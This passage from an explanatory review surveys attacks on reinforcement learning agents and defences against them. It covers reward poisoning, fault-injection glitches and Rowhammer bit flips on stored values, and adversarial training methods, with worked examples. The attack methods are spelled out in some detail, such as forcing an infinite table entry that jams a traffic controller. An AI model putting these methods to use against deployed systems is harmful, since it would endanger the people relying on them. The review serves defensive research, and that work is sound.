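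A lower learning rate makes runs of flipped rewards less dangerous. Two flips in a row turn an entry of 1 negative at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.01 it takes 69. But with a lower rate, the agent also repairs false entries more slowly. If an attacker lowers an entry from 1 to −10, the agent needs 6 true rewards to bring it back above 0.8 at α = 0.5, 31 at α = 0.125 and 399 at α = 0.01.

Majadas and colleagues tested only SARSA, which may be more vulnerable to this attack than Q-learning. If a SARSA agent explores by taking a move with a negative entry, that value also enters the update for the previous move. Q-learning would use the best entry in the cell instead. The attack would be easy to detect in these grids because true rewards are never negative.

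### More exploration or less?

Majadas and colleagues conclude that low exploration rates are more resilient, while Wan and colleagues raise the exploration rate to repair faults. The two findings are compatible because they concern different attacks. A bit flip damages the value table once and leaves later rewards correct, so every extra attempt at an underrated action brings the table closer to the correct values. When an attacker keeps flipping rewards, extra attempts also add false rewards.

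The experiments also measure success differently. Majadas and colleagues measured the reward that agents earned while they were still exploring, so random moves lowered the score even if the table was correct. Agents with an exploration rate above 0.7 behaved almost randomly even without any attack. Wan and colleagues measured how often agents reached the goal after training, so reward lost to extra exploration during training did not count.

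Neither study supports switching exploration off. An agent that never explores can't retry a move after a bad run. In the grids with flipped rewards, agents with a low exploration rate recovered partly because they still reached the goal often and received more true rewards than false ones.

Majadas and colleagues also tested agents whose exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes. With fewer than 30% of the rewards flipped from the start, these agents reached the goal almost as quickly as unattacked agents. At 30% and 40%, their performance worsened once the exploration rate had become low, as one would expect if exploration had been helping them recover from bad runs. At 50% or more, they failed throughout.

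The rule for choosing random moves matters too. With *softmax* exploration, the agent chooses an action more often the higher its Q-value is, and a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the best one. When 30% of the rewards were flipped, softmax agents did worse than ε-greedy agents and did not recover. One likely reason is that flipped rewards shrink the differences between Q-values. This makes a softmax agent choose worse actions more often, whereas an ε-greedy agent's non-random choices depend only on which value is highest. For example, at a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent with two actions whose values differ by 0.2 takes the better one 88% of the time, but only 69% of the time if the difference shrinks to 0.08.

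Li and Yablon, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Online Reinforcement Learning Agents in MDPs*, give another reason why exploring less can help. Their agent chooses between whole paths, some of which share a stretch. On each trip, the attacker can change the rewards with a certain probability and only by a limited total amount. If the agent samples all paths equally, the attacker can also falsify the rewards on a shared stretch during trips along other paths. This can change the target path's estimated value by more than the limit for that path alone. An ε-greedy agent takes the other paths less often, so this extra effect shrinks on the path it uses most. In their experiment, the ε-greedy agent performed better under the same attack than the agent that sampled paths randomly.

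But an attacker can also exploit the agent's preference for one path. In one example, three paths have true rewards of 8, 3 and −2.01, and the attacker can change the reward by 4 per trip on average. If the agent first tries each path 100 times, the attacker can make them appear worth 4, 7 and 1.99. The agent then prefers the second path, which shares a stretch with the third. For about two thirds of the next 1,500 trips, the attacker raises the reward on the shared stretch whenever the agent takes the second path. It then lowers the reward on the rest of that path. By the end, the estimates are 4, 4.161 and 4.163, so the worst path looks best. The attacker could not have achieved this by altering only the unshared parts of the best and worst paths.

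### How few tests use the same attack

The available experiments don't show which algorithm is safest against false values or rewards. Klima and colleagues tested five algorithms against the same attack, but it changed actions rather than values or rewards. Wan and colleagues varied how Q-learning stores its values, and Majadas and colleagues varied exploration but used only SARSA.

Slooff and colleagues attacked five versions of Q-learning, but the fault counts for these versions are not comparable, partly because the published clock-glitch searches cover different shares of the update: about 27% in standard Q-learning, 12% in Robust Q-learning and 10% in the version with three copies of the table.

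Studies that propose a new algorithm often compare it mainly with the unprotected original algorithm. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), for example, tests ordinary Q-learning and its own robust versions in a grid world where true average rewards lie between 0 and 10. In the main attack, the attacker shifts some of the rewards by −10,000. Ordinary Q-learning has large errors, while the robust version stays close to the correct values. The experiment does not show how SARSA or Double Q-learning would perform under this attack.

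*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It tests several versions of Q-learning on a grid, using the same 500 random seeds and fifteen attacks for each, and reports each version's worst result. However, the attacks falsify the agent's observations rather than its value table. A similar test for value tables would put the same false entries into the tables of agents with different update rules but the same learning and exploration rates. It would need both entries that are too high and entries that are too low, because a rule that resists one kind can be especially sensitive to the other.

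## Do the attacks work on robots, drones and neural networks?

Researchers have tested attacks and simulated hardware faults on agents that steer cars, fly drones and control traffic lights, mostly in simulators. A very small change can ruin such an agent's performance. For example, a single false value in memory jammed a simulated road junction. Making an agent do what the attacker wants is harder, but some attacks on rewards achieve it.

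### Two early tests

Clark, Doran and Glisson (2018), in *A Malicious Attack on the Machine Learning Policy of a Robotic System*, designed and then attacked a robotic vehicle that used Q-learning to choose its route in real time as its surroundings changed. They call their attack indirect, which suggests that they influenced what the vehicle sensed or learned instead of overwriting its stored values. The manipulation worked, which is evidence that such an attack is possible. However, they describe the study as an initial assessment, and it involved a single vehicle, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

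In the same year, *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training* (Bai, Niu and colleagues, 2018) described an attack on a deep Q-network that was learning to find the best path for a simulated robot. The "Q table" in the title refers loosely to the Q-values that the network calculates. The attacker uses changes in these values during training to find vulnerable points, where an altered input misleads the network. Bai and colleagues found such inputs in several simulated experiments. Because the attacker reads the Q-values but doesn't overwrite them, the method is more like false observations than the glitches described earlier.

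### Driving the wrong way in Duckietown

Duckietown is an open-source platform for teaching and research on small self-driving vehicles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023) trained an agent in the platform's simulator to follow a lane using camera images. The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. A PPO agent has no table of Q-values to damage, but it still depends on its rewards.

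Duckietown compares two attacks. Small changes to the camera images made the agent drive in circles, while tampering with the rewards made it drive along the road in the wrong direction. The second result is arguably more worrying, because the agent had learned the wrong goal rather than lost the ability to drive. An attacker could cause this by reversing the sign of a reward for progress along the lane.

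Hosseini and colleagues report that the agent's performance fell rapidly after the attacks. They left tests on the real vehicle, the DuckieBot, to future work.

### How far a drone flies after bits flip

Besides their grid experiments, Wan and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly through a building for as long as possible without hitting anything, with no set destination. It used images from a front-facing camera to choose among 25 actions. The researchers first trained its whole five-layer neural network, then continued to train the last two layers while the drone flew. During this second stage, they flipped random bits in a single step.

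The table shows how many metres the drone flew on average before a collision:

| When the bits flipped | Up to 0.01% of bits | Up to 0.1% | Up to 1% | Up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of training | 132 | 131 | 127 | 125 |
| Middle third | 133 | 128 | 124 | 118 |
| Last third | 132 | 129 | 119 | 105 |

Late faults did more damage, as they did on the grid. Even the worst case in the table reduced the drone's flight distance by only about a fifth. This loss is hard to compare with the apparently larger ones on the grid, because a drone that crashes a little early still gets credit for the distance it flew, while a grid agent that misses its goal gets none.

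Permanent faults were worse. The drone flew only 28 metres when one bit in a thousand was stuck at 1 throughout this stage of training, and 116 metres when the same share was stuck at 0. The grid experiments had shown the same contrast.

Wan and colleagues also flipped bits after training. An error in a camera image did little harm because the next image replaced it, but an error in a weight did much more harm because the network reused the corrupted weight for every image and at many positions within each one.

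The first two layers withstood errors best because later steps discard many of the false values. The last layer was the most vulnerable because its output directly determines the drone's action. These faults were random, but an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would presumably start with the last layer.

### Glitching a small neural network

The drone's faults existed only in software, but Slooff and colleagues disturbed a real microcontroller while it ran a deep Q-network on the non-slippery version of Frozen Lake. The network's 340 weights are few by modern standards, but a value table for the same map needs only 64 entries.

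To attack the learning process, the researchers loaded the weights from just before episode 1, 100 or 199, ran one training step and glitched the supply voltage while the chip was updating the weights. For each episode, they tried at least 10,000 glitch settings three times each. Between 29% and 35% of the settings changed the weights at least once. In the most successful trial for each episode, all 340 weights became NaN (not a number).

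An update to a value table changes one entry, but a training step in a neural network rewrites all the weights. Slooff and colleagues used Adam, a standard training method that multiplies the change to every weight by a common factor. If a glitch turned this factor into NaN, every weight would become NaN in one step, even a weight that needed no change, because 0 × NaN is NaN. They did not trace the cause, so this is only one possible explanation.

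An agent with such a network can't choose sensibly in any cell because every Q-value it calculates is NaN, and more training won't repair the network.

A deep Q-network keeps a second, older copy of its weights for stability. If the glitch damages only the main copy, the program could check for NaN before it next updates the second copy, and restore the older weights. The researchers did not test this or measure whether the network could recover from smaller errors.

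They also attacked a trained network while it was choosing a move. In the start cell, for example, a glitch could make the agent go left into the edge of the map instead of down. This changed one move and left the weights intact.

Such faults were rare and took time to find. The network takes about 32,000 clock cycles to evaluate one cell, and the attacker has to hit a suitable one. The searches covered only about 4% of the possible moments, and a search of 10,000 trials took roughly four to eight hours. Most of the faults found occurred before the first layer's calculations or just as they began, so they may not have disturbed the Q-values at all. Clock glitches were also harder to time than in attacks on the value table.

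These figures don't show whether a network is safer than a table, because they depend too much on how the researchers searched. When they tried one moment in every 200 clock cycles, 0.44% of the trials produced a wrong action. When they tried every cycle within the first 200, the figure was 2.95%. The same network looked almost seven times as vulnerable in the second search. As with the earlier fault counts, a comparison with the value table would be even less reliable.

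### A traffic jam from one infinite value

The largest value table that Slooff and colleagues attacked belonged to a traffic-light controller for a four-way junction. The table had 512 entries, with a row for each of 256 combinations of queue lengths and a column for each of two light settings. The controller ran on the real chip, but the junction and cars were simulated. Every five seconds, the controller chose a setting and received a reward based on how much the cars' total waiting time had changed.

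The controller started with a trained table and continued to learn. In the first episode, the researchers glitched the table updates until one entry held positive infinity, then stopped. The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, which they report as a 148-fold increase, and the average queue grew from about 7 cars to 35. The controller did not recover in the remaining 99 episodes. Each episode lasted 20,000 simulated seconds, and the controller made about 400,000 decisions over the full run.

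The infinite value made the controller prefer one setting however long the other queues became. The junction jammed, and the controller kept returning to the same few combinations of long queues. The infinity spread to the entries for those combinations, reaching about 13 of the table's 512 entries within 200 decisions, or 17 simulated minutes. By the end, only about 20 entries, or 4%, were infinite. That share is a poor measure of the harm, because the intact entries described traffic that the controller now rarely encountered.

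The researchers ran the test only three times, on one simulated junction. The effect was so large and consistent that chance is unlikely to explain it, but a different junction might jam less badly.

Timing mattered here as well, although the attacker needs to succeed only once. Glitches produced positive infinity only in two short periods, totaling about 90 of the update's 777 clock cycles. At other times, they mostly produced finite numbers close to the correct value.

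The controller's final choice of setting was much harder to manipulate. The researchers tested two combinations of queues, one where the first setting was best and one where the second was. They tried 4,520 glitches on each, covering the whole period in which the chip compares the two values. None changed the choice, and 99–100% crashed the device. In a wider search, some glitches changed the choice once but never again when repeated. Finally, the researchers checked all 256 combinations and found none in which a glitch worked more than half the time.

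On Frozen Lake, by contrast, some voltage glitches reliably forced the agent to go up. One possible reason is that an agent with four actions makes a chain of comparisons, while the traffic controller makes only one, so a glitch strong enough to disturb that comparison may halt the program. The researchers did not try clock glitches on the traffic controller, though these had been the more reliable method in several earlier tests.

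An attacker could still try to give one road a green light by writing a false value into the table during learning. Keeping three copies of the table corrected the faults tested on this controller, but glitches still halted it.

### Poisoning rewards without knowing the agent

Glitching requires access to the chip and detailed knowledge of its program. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) studied an attacker who needs neither. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and has little memory or computing power. At each step, they see the state, the action and the reward, and can change the reward before the agent receives it. They try to make the best policy the agent ever learns as bad as possible.

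The simplest attack adds a fixed amount to the reward at random moments. Xu and colleagues prove that this achieves nothing if all episodes have the same length, because every policy then gains or loses the same amount on average, so their ranking stays the same. In their experiments, the attack usually had little effect.

Their own two attacks start from an arbitrary policy, which the attacker generates at random:

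- **Action evasion** penalises the agent whenever it takes the action that the random policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid one action in each state.
- **Action inducing** penalises the agent whenever it takes any other action. The agent learns to copy the random policy.

Making an agent avoid one random action per state can make a task impossible. On the small Frozen Lake map, the agent can enter the goal only by moving right from the cell beside it. The random policy has a one-in-four chance of choosing "right" there, and if it does, a large enough penalty teaches the agent never to enter the goal. The agent may also have to avoid a necessary move elsewhere. But in an open space with many routes, it can usually find a detour. Action inducing works better there, because an agent that follows random directions is unlikely to reach the goal.

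Both attacks need few false rewards, because the agent soon learns to avoid the actions that bring penalties. For example, an agent with four actions and an exploration rate of 0.1 eventually takes the penalised action on only 2.5% of its moves under action evasion. Under action inducing, which penalises three of the four actions, it takes a penalised action on 7.5% of its moves. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for agents that find a nearly optimal policy and mostly follow it.

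For tasks such as walking, where each action is a set of continuous motor commands, the attacker penalises commands that are either close to the random policy's choice or far from it.

The researchers tested the attacks on eight simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making robots walk or swim. They used two variants of the deep Q-network and four other algorithms, among them PPO, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker had three limits:

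- It could alter between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps, depending on the test.
- The total change in an episode had to be smaller than the difference between the best and worst possible returns.
- No single change could exceed a fixed size, which was larger than that difference divided by the maximum number of steps.

Although the attacks interfere sparingly, the third limit lets them make large changes to individual rewards. If an episode has 200 steps and can earn a total of between 0 and 100, the average reward per step is between 0 and 0.5, and the attacker may change a single reward by more than 0.5.

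In most of the tests, at least one of the two attacks left the agent with a poor policy. The researchers tested the policy throughout training and counted its best result, so an attack would have counted as a failure even if the agent learned the task and later forgot it. Action evasion did much more damage than action inducing to one algorithm on a running robot, but less to a deep Q-network that had to drive a car up a hill. On the landing task, the attacks failed against one variant of the deep Q-network, possibly because that variant did not learn as efficiently as the theory assumes.

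Larger penalties did more harm until they were large enough to make the agent stop taking an action. Increasing a penalty beyond that size changes little.

These attacks cannot make an agent learn a behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) present one that can, even without knowledge of the algorithm or the environment. They report that it led agents to learn various target policies in several standard test tasks, with limited changes to the rewards.

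*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) considers an attacker with more knowledge. The target is a deep reinforcement learning agent that controls a wireless network, and the attacker knows both the environment and the agent's learning algorithm. It interferes only when the agent is doing well, either by reversing the sign of the reward or by multiplying it by a factor below 1.

The condition "only when the agent is doing well" matters most for the second method. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 would leave the best policy unchanged, but shrinking only the high rewards can remove the advantage of good actions. If a good action earns 10 and a mediocre one earns 2, reducing only the higher reward to 1 makes the agent learn to prefer the mediocre action.

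### From the laboratory to systems in use

None of these studies attacked a robot, vehicle or controller in everyday use. Slooff and colleagues state that they worked only with their own programs and equipment, not with commercial products. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried out their test of which tasks are vulnerable on standard research tasks with simulated robots. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues gave the clearest physical demonstration by testing a backdoor on real robots, but they had trained the policies themselves in a simulator they controlled.

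To glitch a traffic controller in use, someone would have to open the cabinet and solve the timing problem described earlier. Falsifying rewards may be easier. Xu and colleagues point out that some recommendation systems and robots learn from human feedback, so a user could poison the rewards by giving dishonest ratings. A user of a shared system normally controls only their own ratings, so they would be weaker than the attacker in the paper's experiments, who sees every step and can alter any reward.

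## What does adversarial training protect against?

In adversarial training, an opponent disturbs the agent while it learns, so the agent practices coping. This protects the agent well against the kind of disturbance it trained with, but much less against other kinds. The opponents usually push the agent off course or falsify what it sees, which doesn't prepare it for false values in memory or false rewards. One exception is a 2026 study of drones, in which the opponent flips bits in the stored policy.

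### A game between two learners

A well-known version of adversarial training is Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. It trains the agent against an opponent, a second learner that interferes with where the agent's moves lead. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, while the opponent tries to minimize it. The two take turns learning, so the opponent looks for new weaknesses each time the agent has adapted.

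Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, adapted this game to value tables. Whenever the agent moves, the opponent names a cell. With a fixed probability R the agent lands in that cell, and otherwise it lands where its move would normally take it. Training repeats two steps:

1. The opponent's policy stays fixed while the agent improves its value table by Q-learning. The agent treats the moves that the opponent disturbs like any other experience.
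2. The agent's policy stays fixed while the opponent learns which cells to name. The opponent gains whatever the agent loses.

On Frozen Lake, an opponent that starts by sending the agent to random cells should soon learn to choose a hole. In the next round, the agent then falls into a hole with probability R on every move. Keeping away from holes does not lower this risk, because the opponent can send the agent to one from anywhere on the map. The agent can reduce its total risk only by making fewer moves, so it learns to finish in fewer moves. If the opponent could push it only into a neighbouring cell, the agent would learn to keep its distance from holes instead.

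### Planning for the worst case without an opponent

If the opponent will always name the worst cell, there is no need to train one. Wang and Zou's own method, Robust Q-learning, builds the worst cell into the agent's update. They write it in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards it becomes

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ(1 − R) · V(s′) + γR · min V]

V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the new cell, and min V is the lowest V of any cell on the map. With R = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning.

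The last term is the same whichever move the agent makes. The rest is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor, γ(1 − R). On Frozen Lake, the worst cell is a hole with a value of 0, so the last term is also 0. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2, Robust Q-learning therefore learns the same table as ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.72.

This can change the agent's route. Suppose the agent can reach a goal worth 1 in three moves or a goal worth 2 in eight. Ordinary Q-learning values these at 0.81 and 0.96, so the agent goes to the distant goal. Robust Q-learning values them at 0.52 and 0.20, so the agent goes to the near one.

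The method also does not teach the agent to avoid dangerous places. In the textbook cliff walk, the agent would still learn the short path along the edge. The κ-operator described earlier, by contrast, lowers the value of cells beside the cliff.

Wang and Zou prove that Robust Q-learning converges under the usual conditions and needs as much experience as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. Unlike RARL, Robust Q-learning doesn't need a simulator in which an opponent can move the agent around.

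They compared the two methods on Taxi, a practice task in which the agent collects a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. The learning rate was 0.2 and the discount factor 0.9. After each round of training, they tested both agents in a world that sent the agent to the lowest-valued state with probability p. They used three settings:

| Probability of disturbance in the test (p) | Probability assumed in training (R) |
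|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 |

Robust Q-learning earned more reward than RARL, and its results varied less during training. Wang and Zou published these results only as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the advantage was.

The test also suits Robust Q-learning, because its update already assumes the disturbance used in the test, whereas RARL's opponent has to learn it. With enough training, a perfect opponent would choose the same worst state, and both methods should arrive at the same table. The result is evidence that Robust Q-learning learns this table faster and more steadily, but not that it protects against more kinds of attack.

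Another of their experiments is closer to poisoning, because the agent was disturbed during training and then tested in the true environment. On 5% or 10% of training moves, the agent landed in a random state. Robust Q-learning then earned much more than ordinary Q-learning on Frozen Lake and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Its advantage grew as p and R increased. However, these disturbances were random, whereas an attacker would choose them.

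### Practising with false observations

An attacker can also falsify what the agent sees without tampering with its moves. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tests how much training under such attacks helps an agent. The test world is a 5 × 5 grid where finding gold gives a reward of 10, hitting a bomb gives −10, and either ends the episode. Every other move gives −1. An episode can last 1,000 moves, so an attacker can do the most damage by keeping the agent wandering. The attacker can report either the agent's true cell or a neighbouring one.

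The paper examines *pessimistic Q-learning*, a defence that Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024. The agent keeps a list of the cells it might be in, starting with all 25. After each observation, it removes the cells that don't fit, and after each move, it works out where that move would have taken it from each remaining cell.

The agent then chooses its moves cautiously. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value among the listed cells, and it takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose two cells are possible. Going right is worth 8 in one and −11 in the other, and going up is worth 6 and 5. The agent goes up, because the lowest value for going up is 5, compared with −11 for going right.

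Pessimistic Q-learning uses this caution when choosing moves during training, when updating the table, and when choosing moves after training. The paper's own variant, PB-GT, uses it only when choosing moves during training, so it isolates the benefit of practice under attack.

All agents first trained for 2,000 ordinary episodes. The pessimistic and PB-GT agents then trained for another 500 episodes with false observations. The researchers repeated this with 500 random seeds and tested each resulting table with both the greedy and the cautious rule.

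They used 21 trained attackers. The fifteen mentioned earlier saw only the agent's true cell, and the other six also saw its list of possible cells. The table shows average returns. "Matched attackers" are the three trained against the same training method and rule, and for the cautious rule these attackers see the list. The last column gives each agent's worst result against any of the 21 attackers or without an attack.

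| Training | Rule after training | No attack | Matched attackers | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | cautious | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Training under attack made little difference by itself (first two rows) because the false observations changed which moves the agent tried but not what it learned from each one. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best action in the next cell, regardless of why the agent made its last move, and in these experiments the updates used the agent's true cells. An opponent like RARL's has more influence on the table because it changes the next cell.

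Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule after training. Switching from the greedy rule to the cautious one improved the worst result for 90% of the pessimistic tables and 76% of the PB-GT tables.

This protection greatly reduced performance when there was no attacker. The pessimistic agent's average return was −687, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning, and 70% of its episodes reached the limit of 1,000 moves. Its list still held between three and four cells on average, and on such a small map these often included a cell next to the bomb. Of the 500 agents, 268 did worst when there was no attack.

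The defence also looked better when the attackers could not see the list, so testing only with those attackers would have badly underestimated the damage. The pessimistic agent's average return was −159 against matched attackers without access to the list and −435 against those with access. For PB-GT with the cautious rule, the return fell from −352 to −611.

The cautious rule reduced reward much less in two other tests. In a version of the grid where the agent can occupy any point, the pessimistic agent earned 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent. Under a matched attack, it earned 2.0, while the ordinary agent earned −20.8.

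On CartPole, a network that had never trained under attack kept the maximum score of 500 with the cautious rule when random noise disturbed its observations, but scored 291 with the greedy rule. The PB-GT network, which had trained under attack, scored only 131 with the greedy rule. These averages come from five seeds and vary widely, but they give no sign that training under attack helped. The cautious rule also takes about 7 times as long to compute each decision on the small grid and 34 times as long on CartPole.

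### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

Adversarial training can also fail when the opponent is too strong or too weak. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. If the opponent pushes the agent off every time, the agent never receives the reward on the other side and has nothing to learn from. If the opponent barely disturbs the agent, the agent doesn't learn to cope. But in an open field the agent could recover from a push that would be fatal on the bridge, so no single strength suits a map that contains both.

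Planning for the worst case has the same problem. Schott and colleagues illustrated it on a grid with a goal in one corner and cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. When they allowed large disturbances, the worst-case plan avoided the path to the goal.

Their solution is to limit how much value the opponent can destroy. An attack is *reward-preserving* if, for every action in every state, an agent that has adapted to it perfectly can still achieve

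value under the worst attack + share × (value without attack − value under the worst attack)

The designer sets the share to a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the opponent may use its full strength, and at 1 it may do no harm. If crossing the bridge is worth 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, a share of 0.6 means the agent must still be able to earn at least 6. With a share of 0.3, the agent on the grid went to the goal again.

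The share also determines when the agent should take a safer route. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 normally and 6 under the worst attack. If the opponent takes as much as the rule allows, a share of 0.6 leaves 6.8 for the bridge and 7.2 for the detour, so the agent learns to take the detour. A share of 0.7 leaves 7.6 for the bridge and 7.4 for the detour, so it learns to cross the bridge.

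The exact values are unknown for large tasks, so Schott and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate how much reward the agent would collect at each attack strength. The program compares 40 possible strengths and finds the greatest one that should preserve the chosen share of the reward. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit, so that the network also trains on other strengths and its estimates stay accurate.

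They tested this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with an opponent that falsified the robot's observations. The robot could already run before the adversarial training, which lasted 30 million steps. Shares between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results over the whole range of attack strengths, and 0.6 was best.

Robots trained against attacks of one constant strength coped well with that strength but less well with much weaker or stronger attacks. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, but the robot trained with a share of 0.6 earned more than the one trained at random strengths, without an attack and at every strength tested. The evidence is limited to three training runs per setting. Schott and colleagues did not run neural-network tests of opponents that change where a move leads, and left those to future work.

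### Does the protection carry over to stored values?

Slooff and colleagues tested Robust Q-learning on their microcontroller, with α = 0.8, γ = 0.96 and R = 0.2, and glitches still corrupted the table. This is unsurprising, because the method changes the update formula but not how the chip calculates and stores the result. After training, the agent chooses its moves with the same code as in standard Q-learning, and voltage glitches again most often forced it to go up.

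Robust Q-learning can spread a finite error to entries that ordinary Q-learning would leave unchanged. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.2, and with the goal counted as a cell worth 0, the correct entries for going right in cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.52, 0.72 and 1. Suppose an attacker sets both entries in cell 1 to −10. When the agent next moves from cell 2 to cell 3, the new evidence is 0.72 × 1 + 0.18 × (−10) = −1.08. With α = 0.5, the entry for going right in cell 2 falls from 0.72 to −0.18. The entry for going left is 0.37, so the agent now turns back in cell 2, although the attacker changed only the entries in cell 1.

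Slooff and colleagues did not measure whether errors spread faster in Robust Q-learning than in standard Q-learning. They also did not glitch the step that recalculates the best value of every cell. Robust Q-learning needs this step to find the worst cell.

The method's one small advantage is that its smaller effective discount factor widens the value gap in cell 1 from 0.081 to 0.145, so an attacker has to make a larger edit to reverse the agent's choice there. This makes little difference to an attacker who can write any number into the table.

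Training with an opponent that alters table entries would probably not help much either. For a given task and update rule, each entry has one correct value, and further learning returns an altered entry to that value. The finished table would be the same as one trained without the opponent, and just as easy to alter.

### Drones that train with flipped bits

In a neural network, many different sets of weights produce nearly the same Q-values, so training can favour a set that still works when some of the weights are wrong. *FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) used such training to protect simulated drones that had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Each drone used a deep Q-network to choose among 25 actions.

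In this study, the "adversarial" errors are bit flips that an attacker chooses in the network's stored weights, not false camera images. The attacker knows the network and where its weights are in memory. One way to flip the bits is Rowhammer, in which a malicious program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that it disturbs neighbouring parts.

The attacker calculates how changing each weight would affect the network's error, then looks for the most harmful bit flips, with at most one per weight. For a single unprotected drone, 60 flips reduced the success rate from 88% to below 10%. The network occupies 1.1 megabytes, or about 9 million bits, so the attacker changed fewer than one bit in 100,000.

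To prepare the network, the researchers added this attack to every training step:

1. The program calculates how to adjust the weights, using a batch of past experience and the intact network.
2. It flips the most harmful bits in a copy of the network and repeats the calculation with the damaged copy.
3. It applies both adjustments to the intact weights.

The drones trained this way in advance, then continued training on their own chips at low voltage. Low voltage causes random bit errors that differ from chip to chip but stay in the same places on each one, so each drone could adapt to its own chip's errors.

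The researchers compared the two kinds of training in a group of drones that shared what they had learned. The table gives the percentage of flights that reached their destination. Voltages are relative to the lowest voltage at which the chip normally works.

| Training | 60 chosen flips | Random errors at 0.70 voltage | 60 chosen flips and random errors at 0.74 voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 24.2% | 9.8% |
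| With chosen flips only | 90.0% | 31.3% | 67.0% |
| With low-voltage errors only | 62.4% | 88.6% | 60.2% |
| With both (FortiSky) | 90.0% | 88.6% | 88.2% |

Each kind of training worked very well against the kind of errors it used. Training with chosen flips hardly helped against random errors at the lowest voltage, but training with low-voltage errors raised the success rate under chosen flips from 15% to 62%. The researchers describe the protection that carries over as small, but in this second case it was substantial. This result partly answers the earlier doubt about BERRY, because it shows that training with random errors can help against an attacker, though many flights still fail.

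The drones also coped with some attacks they had not trained for. After training against attacks that flipped 40 bits, they still succeeded on 90% of flights when the attacker flipped 60 bits, but on fewer than 60% when the attacker flipped 160. They succeeded on about 86% when the attacker's changes followed a different mathematical limit.

These are the most encouraging results for stored values, but they come from simulated flights and involve neural networks. The study also reports no tests with infinity or NaN, and training could hardly prepare a network for a NaN weight.

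### What if the opponent falsifies the rewards?

None of these experiments trained an agent against an opponent that falsifies rewards. Wang and Zou name uncertain rewards as a subject for future work. They cite a 2020 study of several agents that learn together with uncertain rewards, but that study assumes the range of possible rewards is known in advance.

Poisoned rewards are a harder problem for adversarial training than the other disturbances. When an opponent pushes the agent or flips bits in its memory, the agent can still learn from the true reward which response works. It cannot do this if the opponent falsifies the reward. If an opponent gives the agent a reward of 0.082 for every bump into the corridor wall, the agent learns to bump into the wall rather than to resist false rewards.

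Planning for disturbed moves gives only slight protection here. In the corridor, a fixed attack needs an attack limit Δ of about 0.064 to hold an ordinary Q-learning agent at the wall. It needs about 0.089 against Robust Q-learning with R = 0.2, and no other value of R raises this noticeably.

An agent could instead plan for the worst possible rewards. If it knew that each reward might be too high by up to Δ, it could subtract Δ from every reward it received. In the corridor, the attacker would then need a Δ of about 0.149. But subtracting Δ is equivalent to the flat penalty per move discussed earlier, which can send the agent into a hole. In a task that never ends, the subtraction doesn't change which policy is best.

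A defender with a simulator could keep the true rewards where the opponent cannot change them. The agent would learn from false rewards, and the defender would judge the resulting route by the true ones. The defender could use many of these trials to choose a learning rate, an exploration rate or a rule for rejecting suspicious rewards. This would train how the agent learns rather than which route it takes, but would still prepare it only for attackers that resemble the opponent. Statistical defences need no opponent but rely on most of the rewards being true.

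## How can an agent learn correctly from partly false rewards?

An attacker who can falsify only a few rewards can still mislead ordinary Q-learning completely if the false rewards can be any size. Only the average reward matters in the long run, so to keep the agent at the corridor wall, the attacker can report a reward of 82 for one bump in a thousand instead of 0.082 for every bump.

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that an attacker who falsifies a small fraction of the rewards can move the learned values arbitrarily far from the correct ones. In one version of the paper's example, going left from one state earns 1 and going right earns −1. An attacker who falsifies 1% of the rewards can replace them with −199 for left and 199 for right. The average reward for left is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1, and the average for right is 1, so the agent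 prefers the wrong move. With false rewards of −10,199 and 10,199, the learned values are off by 102, and larger false rewards increase the error further.

### Averages that resist extreme values

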